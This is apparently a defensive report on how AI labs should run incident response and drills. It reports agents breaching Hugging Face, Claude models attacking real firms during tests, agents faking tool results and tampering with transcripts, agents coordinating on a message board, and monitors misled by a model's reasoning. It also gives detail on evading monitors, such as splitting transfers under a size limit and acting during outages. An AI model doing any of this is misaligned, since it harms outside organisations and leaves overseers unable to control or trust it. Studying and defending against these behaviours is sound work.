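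An earlier page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Staff let the run continue after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. A page "more than a day" before the first theft of data from Hugging Face, early on 11 July, could have come as late as 10 July, two days after the agents had got back onto the internet. OpenAI's better evidence is that it has extended the monitors to work they did not cover before, and that a severe alert now comes with an instruction to pause. These changes could also help other labs, since Anthropic's models have got into real systems during security tests too.

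### When safeguards block the responders

After the attack, Hugging Face needed to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, and it wanted AI models to help. Analysts had to give the models real attack commands and malicious code, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked many of these requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to noze, the models did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one.

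Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on its own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reported that decoding the agents' hidden data revealed four times more exposed secrets than the first scan. Replacing only the secrets from that scan would have left most of the exposed ones in use. A model's refusal can therefore make a restoration check less complete as well as slower.

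Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, used the case to argue for models without such limits. He said that responders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code during an attack, and that attackers don't respect safeguards anyway (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument because his company depends on openly available models. His description of the problem is still convincing, since a defender whose model refuses to help loses time that an attacker may be using.

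The argument is weaker as a case for removing safeguards for everyone. A thief can claim to be a responder, and a request to explain malicious code looks much the same from either. The US government was worried enough about this in June to block distribution of two Anthropic models, after reports that users could get round Fable's limits on cyberattacks. Sacks is right that refusing a task achieves little if a free model can do it equally well, but the best commercial models may be able to do things that free ones can't, and refusing those tasks still protects people.

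The OpenAI incident shows a slightly different risk of relaxing safeguards. OpenAI had relaxed them to test its agents, and no outsider was asking for help with an attack. In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anyone who relaxes safeguards to let a model study attacks should therefore consider what the model itself may do, as well as what its user may do with the answers.

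Hugging Face advised companies to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run on their own servers. It did not call for removing safeguards from commercial models. Running a model on its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The drawback is that a large model needs expensive hardware and somebody who can operate it, and a small hospital or school district is unlikely to have either.

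The main alternative is to vet defenders in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme for this in February, five months before the attack, and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced its expansion in May. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme only after the attack. Anthropic has a similar scheme with three levels of access, and says its Defense Access level covers incident response and malware analysis. Users without approval can still ask for help with tasks such as reviewing their own code, but Anthropic warns that its safeguards may interrupt malware analysis.

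Advance approval seems the best compromise for most organisations, provided they apply before they need it. Defenders have little time to fill in a form during an intrusion, and a provider that has to decide within minutes will find it hard to check their answers. These programmes also have to reach defenders who have never heard of them. OpenAI has started a pilot through MS-ISAC, a US organisation that supports public hospitals, schools, utilities and local governments.

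An AI lab investigating its own agents can usually get a model without safeguards, but it has to monitor that model too. The logs the model reads may contain working passwords, details of the lab's defences and messages that the agents wrote to persuade one another. In July, one agent had doubts about attacking Hugging Face until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Reading thousands of such messages could also influence the investigating model.

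The lab can replace the exposed credentials before the analysis starts, give the model a read-only copy of the logs, and run it without access to the network or the incident channel. The model should come from a different family than the agents under investigation, since a model from the same family might share their tendencies. People should check its main conclusions against the original records, especially any conclusion that restarting is safe.

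## Drills that lower defences or are mistaken for reality

Unlike an incident, a drill happens when the organisation chooses, so it should be safe, and most drills are. They go wrong in three main ways: the organisers switch off a real safeguard, somebody confuses the drill with reality, or the people being tested learn the plan beforehand.

An ordinary office fire drill can go wrong in three ways. The manager may disconnect the alarm from the fire brigade so that no engine comes, then forget to reconnect it. If a pan catches fire in the kitchen during the drill, staff may ignore the smoke because they think it is part of the exercise. And if everybody knows that the drill starts at 11:00, many will already have their coats on, so the evacuation time won't show how quickly they would leave in a real fire.

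AI labs have published little about their own emergency drills. But they run huge numbers of security tests, and some of these have gone wrong in similar ways.

### The test at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test. A nuclear plant that loses its power supply still has to pump water through the reactor, and engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could drive the pumps briefly as it slowed down. A 1982 test on another of the plant's reactors showed that the power didn't last long enough. The fourth reactor went into service in December 1983 without being tested this way.

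*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) is a report by an advisory group to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. It corrected the group's 1986 account, which had relied on Soviet experts who blamed almost everything on the operators.

The operators began reducing the reactor's power early on 25 April 1986. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, an approved step in the test plan. The controller of the Kiev power grid then asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor ran at about half power until 23:10 with the emergency cooling still off.

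The delay also kept the reactor at half power for hours. This and the steep reduction that followed led to a build-up of xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and slows the reaction. As the operators lowered the power for the test, it dropped to 30 megawatts instead of the planned 700, for reasons nobody has established. They went ahead with the test at 200 megawatts, the most they could reach even with almost all the control rods withdrawn.

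By then they had switched off or weakened several protections. The advisory group concluded that most of these changes had not caused the accident.

| Protection | What the operators did | The advisory group's view |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Disconnected it for about 11 hours, with the chief engineer's approval | Did not affect the accident, but showed a poor attitude to safety |
| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop | Blocked it, as normal procedures required at low power | Might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
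| Automatic shutdown when water in the steam drums is low | Failed to reset one of its two trip levels | Made no difference, because the other level still worked |
| Minimum control-rod margin, equivalent to 15 rods | Let it fall to about 8 | Made the reactor unstable and its shutdown rods dangerous |

At 01:23:40 the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the power surged. The control rods had graphite sections at their ends, so when the fully withdrawn rods began to move in, they briefly increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. The group thought this was probably decisive but couldn't be certain. Engineers had discovered the flaw at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

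Switching off safeguards therefore mattered less than early accounts suggested. The operators had blocked the turbine shutdown so that they could repeat the test, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International estimated that this delayed the accident by only 39 seconds. The advisory group criticised the operators most harshly for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different condition from the one they had planned for. As some critics replied, no rule forbade a test at 200 megawatts, but nobody had worked out whether it was safe.

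An AI lab can make the same mistake on a much smaller scale. Suppose it plans to switch off a monitor for 20 minutes at 14:00, while its agents are idle, to test the backup. If the test slips to 23:00, the agents may be busy and a different engineer may be on call. The delay should cancel the approval, and staff should turn the monitor back on and request approval again once they know the new conditions.

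The lab also has to recognise which tests need this kind of approval. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA published with INSAG-7, said it was wrong to treat the Chernobyl test as purely electrical, because the test interfered with the reactor's protection system. The rules at the time didn't require the plant's managers to consult the reactor's designers. Someone at a lab could easily file a test of the backup log server under routine maintenance, even though the test cuts off a monitor's data.

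After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet plants introduced a two-key system for bypassing emergency protection. At an AI lab, a drill that disables a real control should need a second person's approval, like any other override.

### False missile warnings at NORAD

NORAD is the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a massive Soviet attack, and its computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, explains that data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers.

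Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. Gates said an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

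Officers could tell the warning was false because they could compare it with data that didn't come through NORAD's display. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, told Carter that officers at other command centres had noticed discrepancies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the radars, which were working normally, and the launch-detection satellites had detected none. According to that account, officials rejected the warning in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation says it took eight.

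Harold Brown, the defense secretary, found this reassuring on the whole, because people had made good decisions and the backup sources had worked. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that if the same error had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, nervous officials might have launched bombers or worse. Sagan's argument is stronger, because a good outcome on a quiet night is little evidence of what would happen in worse conditions.

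An AI lab needs a similar cross-check. An engineer who receives an alert that an agent is copying model weights should be able to check the network traffic through a system that doesn't receive drill data. If the traffic is normal, the alert may be part of a drill or a fault. If data is leaving, the engineer should treat the alert as real, even if a drill is scheduled.

Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the software was already running as a test on NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that four months of investigation had neither reproduced the exact failure nor established whether a person or a computer was at fault.

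NORAD could prevent a repeat without knowing the precise cause. It required anyone connecting the test computer to the main system to warn everyone concerned first, and later moved testing to a separate $16 million site. The GAO thought this type of false alarm should not recur, because NORAD would no longer test software on the live system.

Another false alarm, on 3 June 1980, began with a routine test message. NORAD checked its communication lines by sending out attack warnings in which the number of missiles was zero. A faulty component replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. The same error happened again three days later. NORAD then switched to test messages that didn't look like warnings. A lab that tests its pagers with "escaped agents: 0" could set off a similar false alarm if that one digit were changed by a fault.

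### Guards who saw the plan

The Y-12 weapons site held a mock attack on 26 June 2003, nine years before trespassers reached its uranium building. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), the exercise was meant to collect realistic data for the site's security plan. The guards did better than computer simulations had predicted, and managers became suspicious.

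Two of the guards at Y-12 had seen simulations of all four attack scenarios the day before the mock attacks. According to the Southeast Missourian, the inspector general called the results "tainted and unreliable" and said that each mock attack cost up to $85,000. The misleading results were a more serious problem than the lost money, because Y-12 might have used them to plan its real defences and overestimated its guards.

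This had also happened in earlier years, when guards learned which building and wall the attackers would target and whether they would create a diversion, according to passages of the report quoted by POGO. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* adds that guards had put up barricades before a test and departed from the site's response plan to improve their performance. The contractor that employed them had a financial interest in good results. It received $2.2 million in award fees for the period through July 2003, and the plant rated its work "outstanding".

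Y-12 had another leak in 2012, weeks after the break-in. *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (Friedman, 2012) investigated an inspection meant to test the guards' knowledge and skills. Officials had sent the test to the site's main contractor in an encrypted email, according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. The contractor forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, and it eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid".

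The email didn't tell anyone to keep the test secret. The guards said they hadn't noticed the heading, which included the words "Test Key". The inspector general doubted their claim that they never meant to cheat, but couldn't disprove it. Encryption had kept the test from outsiders, but the people taking it were insiders, so a list of who was allowed to see it would have been more useful.

### Claude on the real internet

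In 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, attacked real companies and treated them as part of a simulation. This was the opposite of the problem at NORAD, where officers saw a simulated attack that looked real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic started the review in July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In the tests that went wrong, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but was given no limits on where it could look. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

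The review found three incidents, and Anthropic discovered a fourth in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | How the exercise broke down | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional company shared its name with a real one | Attacked the real company in four runs, copied user data and deleted an account |
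| Claude Mythos 5 | Fictional instructions told staff to install a software package that didn't exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 real systems installed |
| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Looked for the target online and broke into another company's systems |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally broke its target, and the command to abandon the task failed | Got into an outsider's machine and collected passwords |

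These runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so anyone watching live would have had plenty of time to stop them, but nobody was watching. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

### How much to blame the models

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so it thought they had "arguably reasonably" taken the real systems for simulations. In September Anthropic put more of the blame on the models, which it said had shown biased reasoning (interpreting evidence to justify what they were already doing) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task despite the harm it might cause).

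Mythos 5 provides the clearest evidence of biased reasoning. Early in its run, it wrote that uploading the package to the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had described about 1% of them that way.

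Researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model was more likely to acknowledge this but carried on just as often. It abandoned its original plan only when a message explicitly stated that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of the replays.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading of pages and data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

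The research model had seemed encouraging in July because it stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

The revised account is more convincing because it draws on experiments as well as the models' own explanations. But Anthropic is still reporting on its own models, and it relies heavily on other AI models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated, which is surely right, because the open connection made the attacks possible. The models' reasoning then led them to use that connection to attack.

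Newer models do better, though not reliably. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct this time, and because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

When a model concludes that it is in an exercise, its reasoning can also mislead the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The organisers of a drill should therefore tell the monitor what is simulated, and the monitor should never rely on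 the model it is watching for that information.

### Tests with deliberate internet access

Sealing the sandbox wouldn't have prevented every incident. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic requires outside testers to start without internet access but allows exceptions, because some tests may need it. When such a test involves an unreleased model, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

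Keeping most tests offline is sensible, but it makes them less realistic. A simulated internet always has flaws, and a model that notices them has good reason to think its actions have no real consequences. This may be acceptable when testing a model's hacking skill but is a bigger problem when testing its restraint.

### Checking the boundary and the exit

Before every drill or test, a technical check should confirm that the exercise is isolated. One simple method is to set up a harmless website outside the lab and try to reach it from inside the exercise. If the website records a visit, the exercise isn't isolated.

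Staff have to run this check from every machine that the model can reach. The research model's way out was through the target computers, which did have internet access, so a check limited to the sandbox could have passed. NORAD's experience suggests also checking that simulated alerts can't reach a live system that acts on them automatically.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that the task has a solution and to have the model itself try to escape first. Humans should closely supervise that attempt, which should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Both requirements address what went wrong, since three of the four incidents began after the model failed to find the answer in its intended target or could no longer reach it. The lab should also end the exercise when the target shuts down. The research model kept going after its target's 24-hour limit because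 its own run had no such limit.

Participants in an exercise also need a way to quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task, found that the command didn't work, and tried seven more times. It got into somebody else's machine only after that. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command and a promise not to penalise its use, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. This safeguard takes very little effort, and staff should test it before the drill starts.

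Telling a model its limits once, at the start of a test, is less effective than reminding it just before it acts. In replays of the Mythos 5 case, a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to access stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour test may have little effect by the end. The lab can repeat the instruction, but should also be able to cut the model's access from outside.

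### Surprise, secrecy and real emergencies

Organisers have to decide whether to announce a drill. An announced drill is safer and teaches people the steps, so it suits a pause control that nobody has used yet, but it reveals little about how fast staff would respond at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A surprise drill measures that better, but people who believe the emergency is real may do something drastic, such as destroying a key the lab still needs or calling the police.

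A good compromise is to run the first drill openly, then tell staff that another will happen within the next two months, without saying which alert will be the drill.

A few people need to know the plan for a surprise drill: the person running it, the person responsible for the lab's real security, and a senior manager who can call it off. The organiser should write down their names and tell them explicitly not to share the plan, an instruction missing from the 2012 email to Y-12. The list should exclude the staff taking the test and any manager whose bonus depends on the result.

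The person responsible for real security can't take part in the drill, because the lab's agents keep working during it. If both on-call engineers spend 45 minutes chasing a simulated escape, nobody will respond to a real one during that time. A lab with only two engineers on call can have one do the drill while the other watches the live system, or pause its agents until the drill is over.

Everyone should also know a phrase that means a real emergency has begun, such as "stop the drill, this is real". The phrase should never appear in a drill's script, and anyone, however junior, should be able to use it. If someone uses it wrongly, the team only has to repeat the drill. Without the phrase, someone who finds a real intruder may spend several minutes convincing colleagues that it isn't part of the exercise.

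Labelling simulated alerts as "exercise" reduces confusion, but a monitored agent that can write that word into an alert can persuade engineers to ignore its real behaviour. An engineer who sees the label should keep responding until someone on the list confirms the drill by phone.

### Whether to tell the monitored system

A lab has reasons to be realistic, honest and predictable with the systems it monitors, but these aims conflict during a drill. Telling an agent that it is in a drill is honest, but the lab then learns only how the agent behaves when it knows about the drill. Telling the agent may also make it more reckless. Anthropic found that its models seemed more willing to do harm when they believed their environment was simulated. If the drill's isolation also fails, the agent may do real damage while believing its actions are harmless.

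Secret drills are more realistic, but each one gives an agent more reason to assume that the next alarm is fake. Suppose a lab runs 12 secret drills a year and has a real emergency once every two years. Over two years, 24 of its 25 alarms will be drills. An agent that assumes every alarm is fake will be right 96% of the time, but wrong about the real emergency. Anthropic suspects that its models may already lean towards this assumption when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulated.

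Telling an agent something false about its limits is worse than telling it nothing. Claude was told "You do not have internet access", which sounded like a safety measure but gave it a reason to dismiss the evidence that it was online. Anthropic now tells testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

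An explicit instruction spoils some tests, such as a test of whether a model would leave its sandbox without being told not to. These tests are legitimate, but they need stronger isolation and live monitoring, and they don't require a false statement about the network.

The best general policy is probably to tell monitored systems that drills happen without notice, that the same limits apply in drills and in real events, and that they must obey an order to stop even if they suspect a drill. The lab then doesn't have to announce each drill, and it can still invent a company or a fire for the scenario, because the system has been told that drills may contain fiction. But everything the lab tells the system about access, permission and how to stop should be true.

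A lab can't be certain how a system would behave in a real emergency, but it can run the same drill with and without an announcement and compare the results. If agents obey a pause order 99% of the time when they know about the drill and 80% of the time when they don't, the lab should plan for 80% or less, since some of the agents that weren't told may have guessed it was a drill.

Much of a containment drill doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Staff can suspend the agent's credentials and check that the servers refuse its next command, or cut a network connection and confirm that nothing gets through. These controls have to work whether or not the agent cooperates, so the lab can test them without deceiving it.

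## What an AI system can learn from an emergency

A lab's own agents can often read what people write during and after an emergency or drill, including chat updates, tickets, call transcripts and any account the company later publishes.

Human intruders already exploit such records. According to FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that US and allied agencies updated in July 2025, members of this criminal group, which steals companies' data and demands money for it, often search a victim's Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for conversations about the break-in. They also frequently join the calls on which staff plan their response, probably to learn how the security team is hunting them. An AI agent may not have to break in, because the lab may already have given it access to the same channels for everyday work.

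### Six routes to an agent

| Route | What an agent can learn | How long it stays useful | What limits the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat channels and tickets | Which control is down, who is on call, pasted passwords | Until staff repair the control or replace the password | A people-only incident channel that agents can't search |
| Meeting transcripts | Plans, suspicions and disagreements | Hours for a plan, years for a team's habits | No automatic transcription of incident calls |
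| Alerts and error messages | What a control blocks, which software version is running | Until staff change the rule or install a patch | Alerts that go only to people, error messages without technical detail |
| Shared files and agent memory | Keys, notes and methods from earlier runs | Until staff delete the notes and replace the keys | Separate storage for each run, wiped afterwards |
| Response plans in code repositories | What triggers a response and what staff do first | Until the next rewrite, often months | A separate repository and printed copies |
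| Published post-mortems | Past weaknesses and how staff found them | Possibly years, if a later model trains on them | Fixing the weakness first and leaving out exact settings |

Chat is probably the hardest source of information to keep from an AI system, because staff want agents to search it. Jones (2025), an engineer at incident.io, which sells incident-response software, reported that the company's AI investigator linked to the Slack message in which another team had announced a relevant change. This saves engineers time, but the same search could also find a message about which monitor is off.

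People speak less carefully than they write, so a call transcript can reveal more than a chat message. Someone on the call may explain why the team suspects one agent, or admit that nobody knows how to stop a certain job.

A detailed error message can show an agent how to get around a control. For example, "Blocked: file exceeds the 5 GB limit" gives it the exact size to stay under. A vague message may be worse, since OpenAI's models probed their surroundings more when their tools didn't work as expected. A better message would be clear about permission without describing the control, such as "You may not send this file. Stop and report this to your supervisor."

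An AI system may need only a machine's software version to find a way to take control of it. OpenAI reported that on 19 July 2026 its agents noticed that the machine underneath their sandbox ran a version of Linux with a recently published flaw. They fetched code that exploited the flaw, adapted it and took control of the machine, which a patch would have prevented.

Shared storage spreads information from one agent to many. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent noticed that the package server's records included files other users had fetched, and inferred that other agents were working alongside it. According to METR, more than 50 agents found the resulting message board within a few hours of the first message, and they posted over a thousand messages. In some cases during training, OpenAI found that agents wrote notes in shared systems, often as a form of memory. Other agents that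 came across the notes sometimes realised they could use the same place to collaborate. If one agent has read a secret, a lab should assume that every agent sharing a writable folder with it may have the secret too.

Good response plans are sensitive because they are specific. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* advises companies to write down who owns each stage of the response, what triggers an escalation and when a stage ends. Staff need this detail because they can't invent a plan during an emergency. But if a lab keeps the plan in the same repository as its code, its coding agents can read it too. Microsoft's guidance recommends AI tools for detecting problems but doesn't discuss which AI systems may read the plan.

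An agent with web access can read a post-mortem the day it comes out, and a later model may learn from it in training. The lab can leave its own report out of its training data, but other people will retell it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. It reported that agents could read credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A filter that blocked only OpenAI's web page would miss that article and others like it.

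### Facts that expire and facts that last

Knowing that monitoring is down until 3 pm is very useful to an agent at 2 pm and almost useless at 4 pm, but knowing that the monitor flags any transfer over 5 GB stays useful until somebody changes the limit.

If a monitor fails for 30 minutes a week, an agent that acts at a random moment has about a 0.3% chance of acting while the monitor is down (30 of 10,080 minutes). An agent that has read a message about the failure can be nearly certain that the monitor is down when it acts. Keeping that message from the agent for the half hour removes this advantage, and it causes little disruption because few people need to know about the failure.

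During an outage, any information about the state of a control should by default go only to the responders' channel until the control is working again. Nobody has time to debate whether each message is sensitive, and if the information is sensitive for only 30 minutes, an hour-long review would finish too late to protect it.

The lab has time to be careful with facts that stay true for a long time. It can keep few copies of these facts, name the people who may read them, and decide in advance what to change if they leak, such as the 5 GB limit.

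An AI system can also learn lasting patterns from old messages about short-lived events. A notice that monitoring will be off for maintenance on Sunday at 2 a.m. is useful only until the maintenance ends, but the system can work out from twelve such notices in a searchable channel that monitoring goes off on the first Sunday of every month. The lab therefore has to restrict access to old outage notices or vary its maintenance schedule.

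### How agents have used what they learned

The best evidence that agents act on this kind of information comes from ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents read the published paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. This belief gave them a reason to tamper with the transcripts, and at least 20% of the agents METR studied clearly showed interest in doing so. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results from the agents' tools, though every case METR found was a small and obvious test.

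The agents also collected unpublished information. Some set up programs that would send details about the scorer to the message board when an agent submitted its work. Others built automatic warnings of container resets, which occasionally restarted the agents' sandboxes. A few tried to cause a reset themselves, which would have erased recent activity from their transcripts, but METR found no evidence that they succeeded.

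The resets are the closest parallel to an outage at a lab. These agents noticed that a disruption could remove part of the record and tried to exploit that. They wanted to fool the scorer, and METR saw no sign in their reasoning that they wanted to deceive human reviewers. But a lab can't rely on that distinction, because the erased record would have been missing for human reviewers too.

OpenAI also reviewed how the agents' habit of leaving messages for other agents developed in training. In one of the training runs for the model behind most of the attack, unauthorised communication overall stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This is good evidence that a model can learn from other agents' misbehaviour during training. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn from post-mortems, because these agents used the channels and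 earned rewards, which may have a stronger effect than reading about what other agents did.

### AI agents as responders

Withholding information from agents is harder when they are helping to deal with the emergency. Companies want this help because an incident produces more records than people can read. At Hugging Face, a language model that sorts through security data first flagged the July attack.

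*Streamlining security investigations with agents*, published by the messaging company Slack in December 2025, describes a team of agents that investigates security alerts. A "Director" agent asks a question, specialist agents look for evidence, and a "Critic" agent checks their findings and builds a timeline. Software gives each agent only the context it needs for its task.

Slack's follow-up post, *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, explains how the agents keep an investigation coherent over many rounds. sysdesign-wiki's summary of the post, *Slack — Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (2026), quotes Slack as passing only three records between agents: the Director's journal, the Critic's review and the timeline. No agent receives the full message history. Slack withholds it because a long history could make agents worse at responding to new information, so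 a lab that adopted this design for secrecy might also get better investigations. But agents could still look up information they weren't passed, so the lab would have to restrict their search tools too.

incident.io's investigator depends on wider access. Jones valued it partly because it found changes elsewhere in the company that an engineer might have missed. An agent that could see only one server's logs wouldn't have found the other team's message.

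METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much responders may come to rely on AI. Three people had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, at an estimated cost of $400,000, and the model produced well over a thousand pages. METR thought the work would have been impossible in that time without AI, but found that the agents doing the analysis made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying.

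GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out, and warned that reading the transcripts might have made it more inclined to collude. METR couldn't use the other model. Outside investigators may have little choice about which model they get, while a lab investigating its own agents can usually choose a more suitable one.

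An AI agent can also cause an emergency. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to explain a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that this led to a critical security incident that exposed sensitive data to people who weren't authorised to see it.

One sensible rule is to let a responder agent read widely or act, but not both. An agent that reads most of the incident record should work offline and keep no memory of it. An agent that can change a live system should receive only its task.

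Responders may want to know, for example, whether an intruder created any accounts. They can give an agent the login records for one server and ask it to list every account created between 13:00 and 15:00, and who created it. They don't need to tell the agent why they are asking, which monitor failed or what they will do next. The agent fills in a fixed form, and a person adds the result to the timeline.

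An agent with limited context may miss something a better-informed colleague would catch. It might report an account as suspicious when another team created it for routine maintenance. A person can check one such report in a minute, but checking hundreds would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. The lab can find out how much context its agents need by rehearsing with the records of an old incident.

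### One message in two versions

Suppose the storage for a lab's logs fills up at 13:40, so its monitor stops receiving records from one group of servers, cluster B. At 13:55 the engineer in charge writes to the other responders, in a channel that no agent can read:

> The log store filled up at 13:40, and the monitor has received nothing from cluster B since. 57 agents there have stopped. Three others are still running because their helpers use a separate key, which Priya is revoking. The backup monitor covers only file transfers. We expect full monitoring by 15:00. Tom (extension 4417) approves any override.

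The rest of the company gets a shorter message:

> We are pausing the agents on cluster B. Please don't restart them or move their work elsewhere. We will update you by 16:00. For urgent questions, phone the security desk.

The short version leaves out three facts that will soon be out of date: when monitoring failed, when it should return and how many agents are still running. It also leaves out facts that will stay true. The most damaging one to reveal would be that the backup monitor covers only file transfers, because an agent could remember this and wait for the next outage to exploit it.

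Everything in the short message is true. "We have paused the agents" would have been false at 13:55, because three were still running. The next update is deliberately scheduled for after the expected repair, so its timing doesn't reveal when monitoring will return.

An agent that reads the short message can still guess that something has gone wrong. The lab can make the guess less useful by using the same wording for every pause, including drills and routine maintenance. Staff will find this frustrating, and anyone with work on cluster B may need a phone call with more detail. Warnings that protect people, such as an order to leave the building, should always go to everyone in full.

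At 15:00 the full message becomes less sensitive, but the separate key and the gap in the backup monitor remain. Fixing the weaknesses is the best way to make those secrets useless to an agent. Once the pause control also stops helpers and the backup monitor covers everything, an agent would gain little from reading the message.

### The argument over secrecy

Many security engineers distrust secrecy because secrets leak, so they argue that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works. An agent that knows about a 5 GB limit per transfer could stay under it by sending 100 GB in 25 transfers of 4 GB each. If the monitor also inspected a random 10% of the smaller transfers, its chance of missing all 25 would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, even if the agent knew both rules.

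Agents can also discover a lot by themselves. The ExploitGym agents worked out within hours how the test generated its secret answers. Babcock and colleagues conceded in 2017 that an AI able to run experiments might learn about its surroundings without any documents.

Secrecy can hurt the defenders too. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen it in May. Outsiders can wait much longer for information. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum early in 2023 and took details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of the breach the following year. After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's first seven-point update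 and described heavy pressure on OpenAI to share more. Other labs need such details because their agents may try the same methods.

The case for secrecy is that a developer controls much of what its own models read, which it could never do with human attackers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) makes this point but still advises companies to consider misbehaving AI systems as possible readers when deciding what to redact. An agent that doesn't know which checks exist can also waste effort. More than 15% of the tasks that the ExploitGym agents' main coordinator handed out were about manipulating transcripts to defeat a check that didn't exist.

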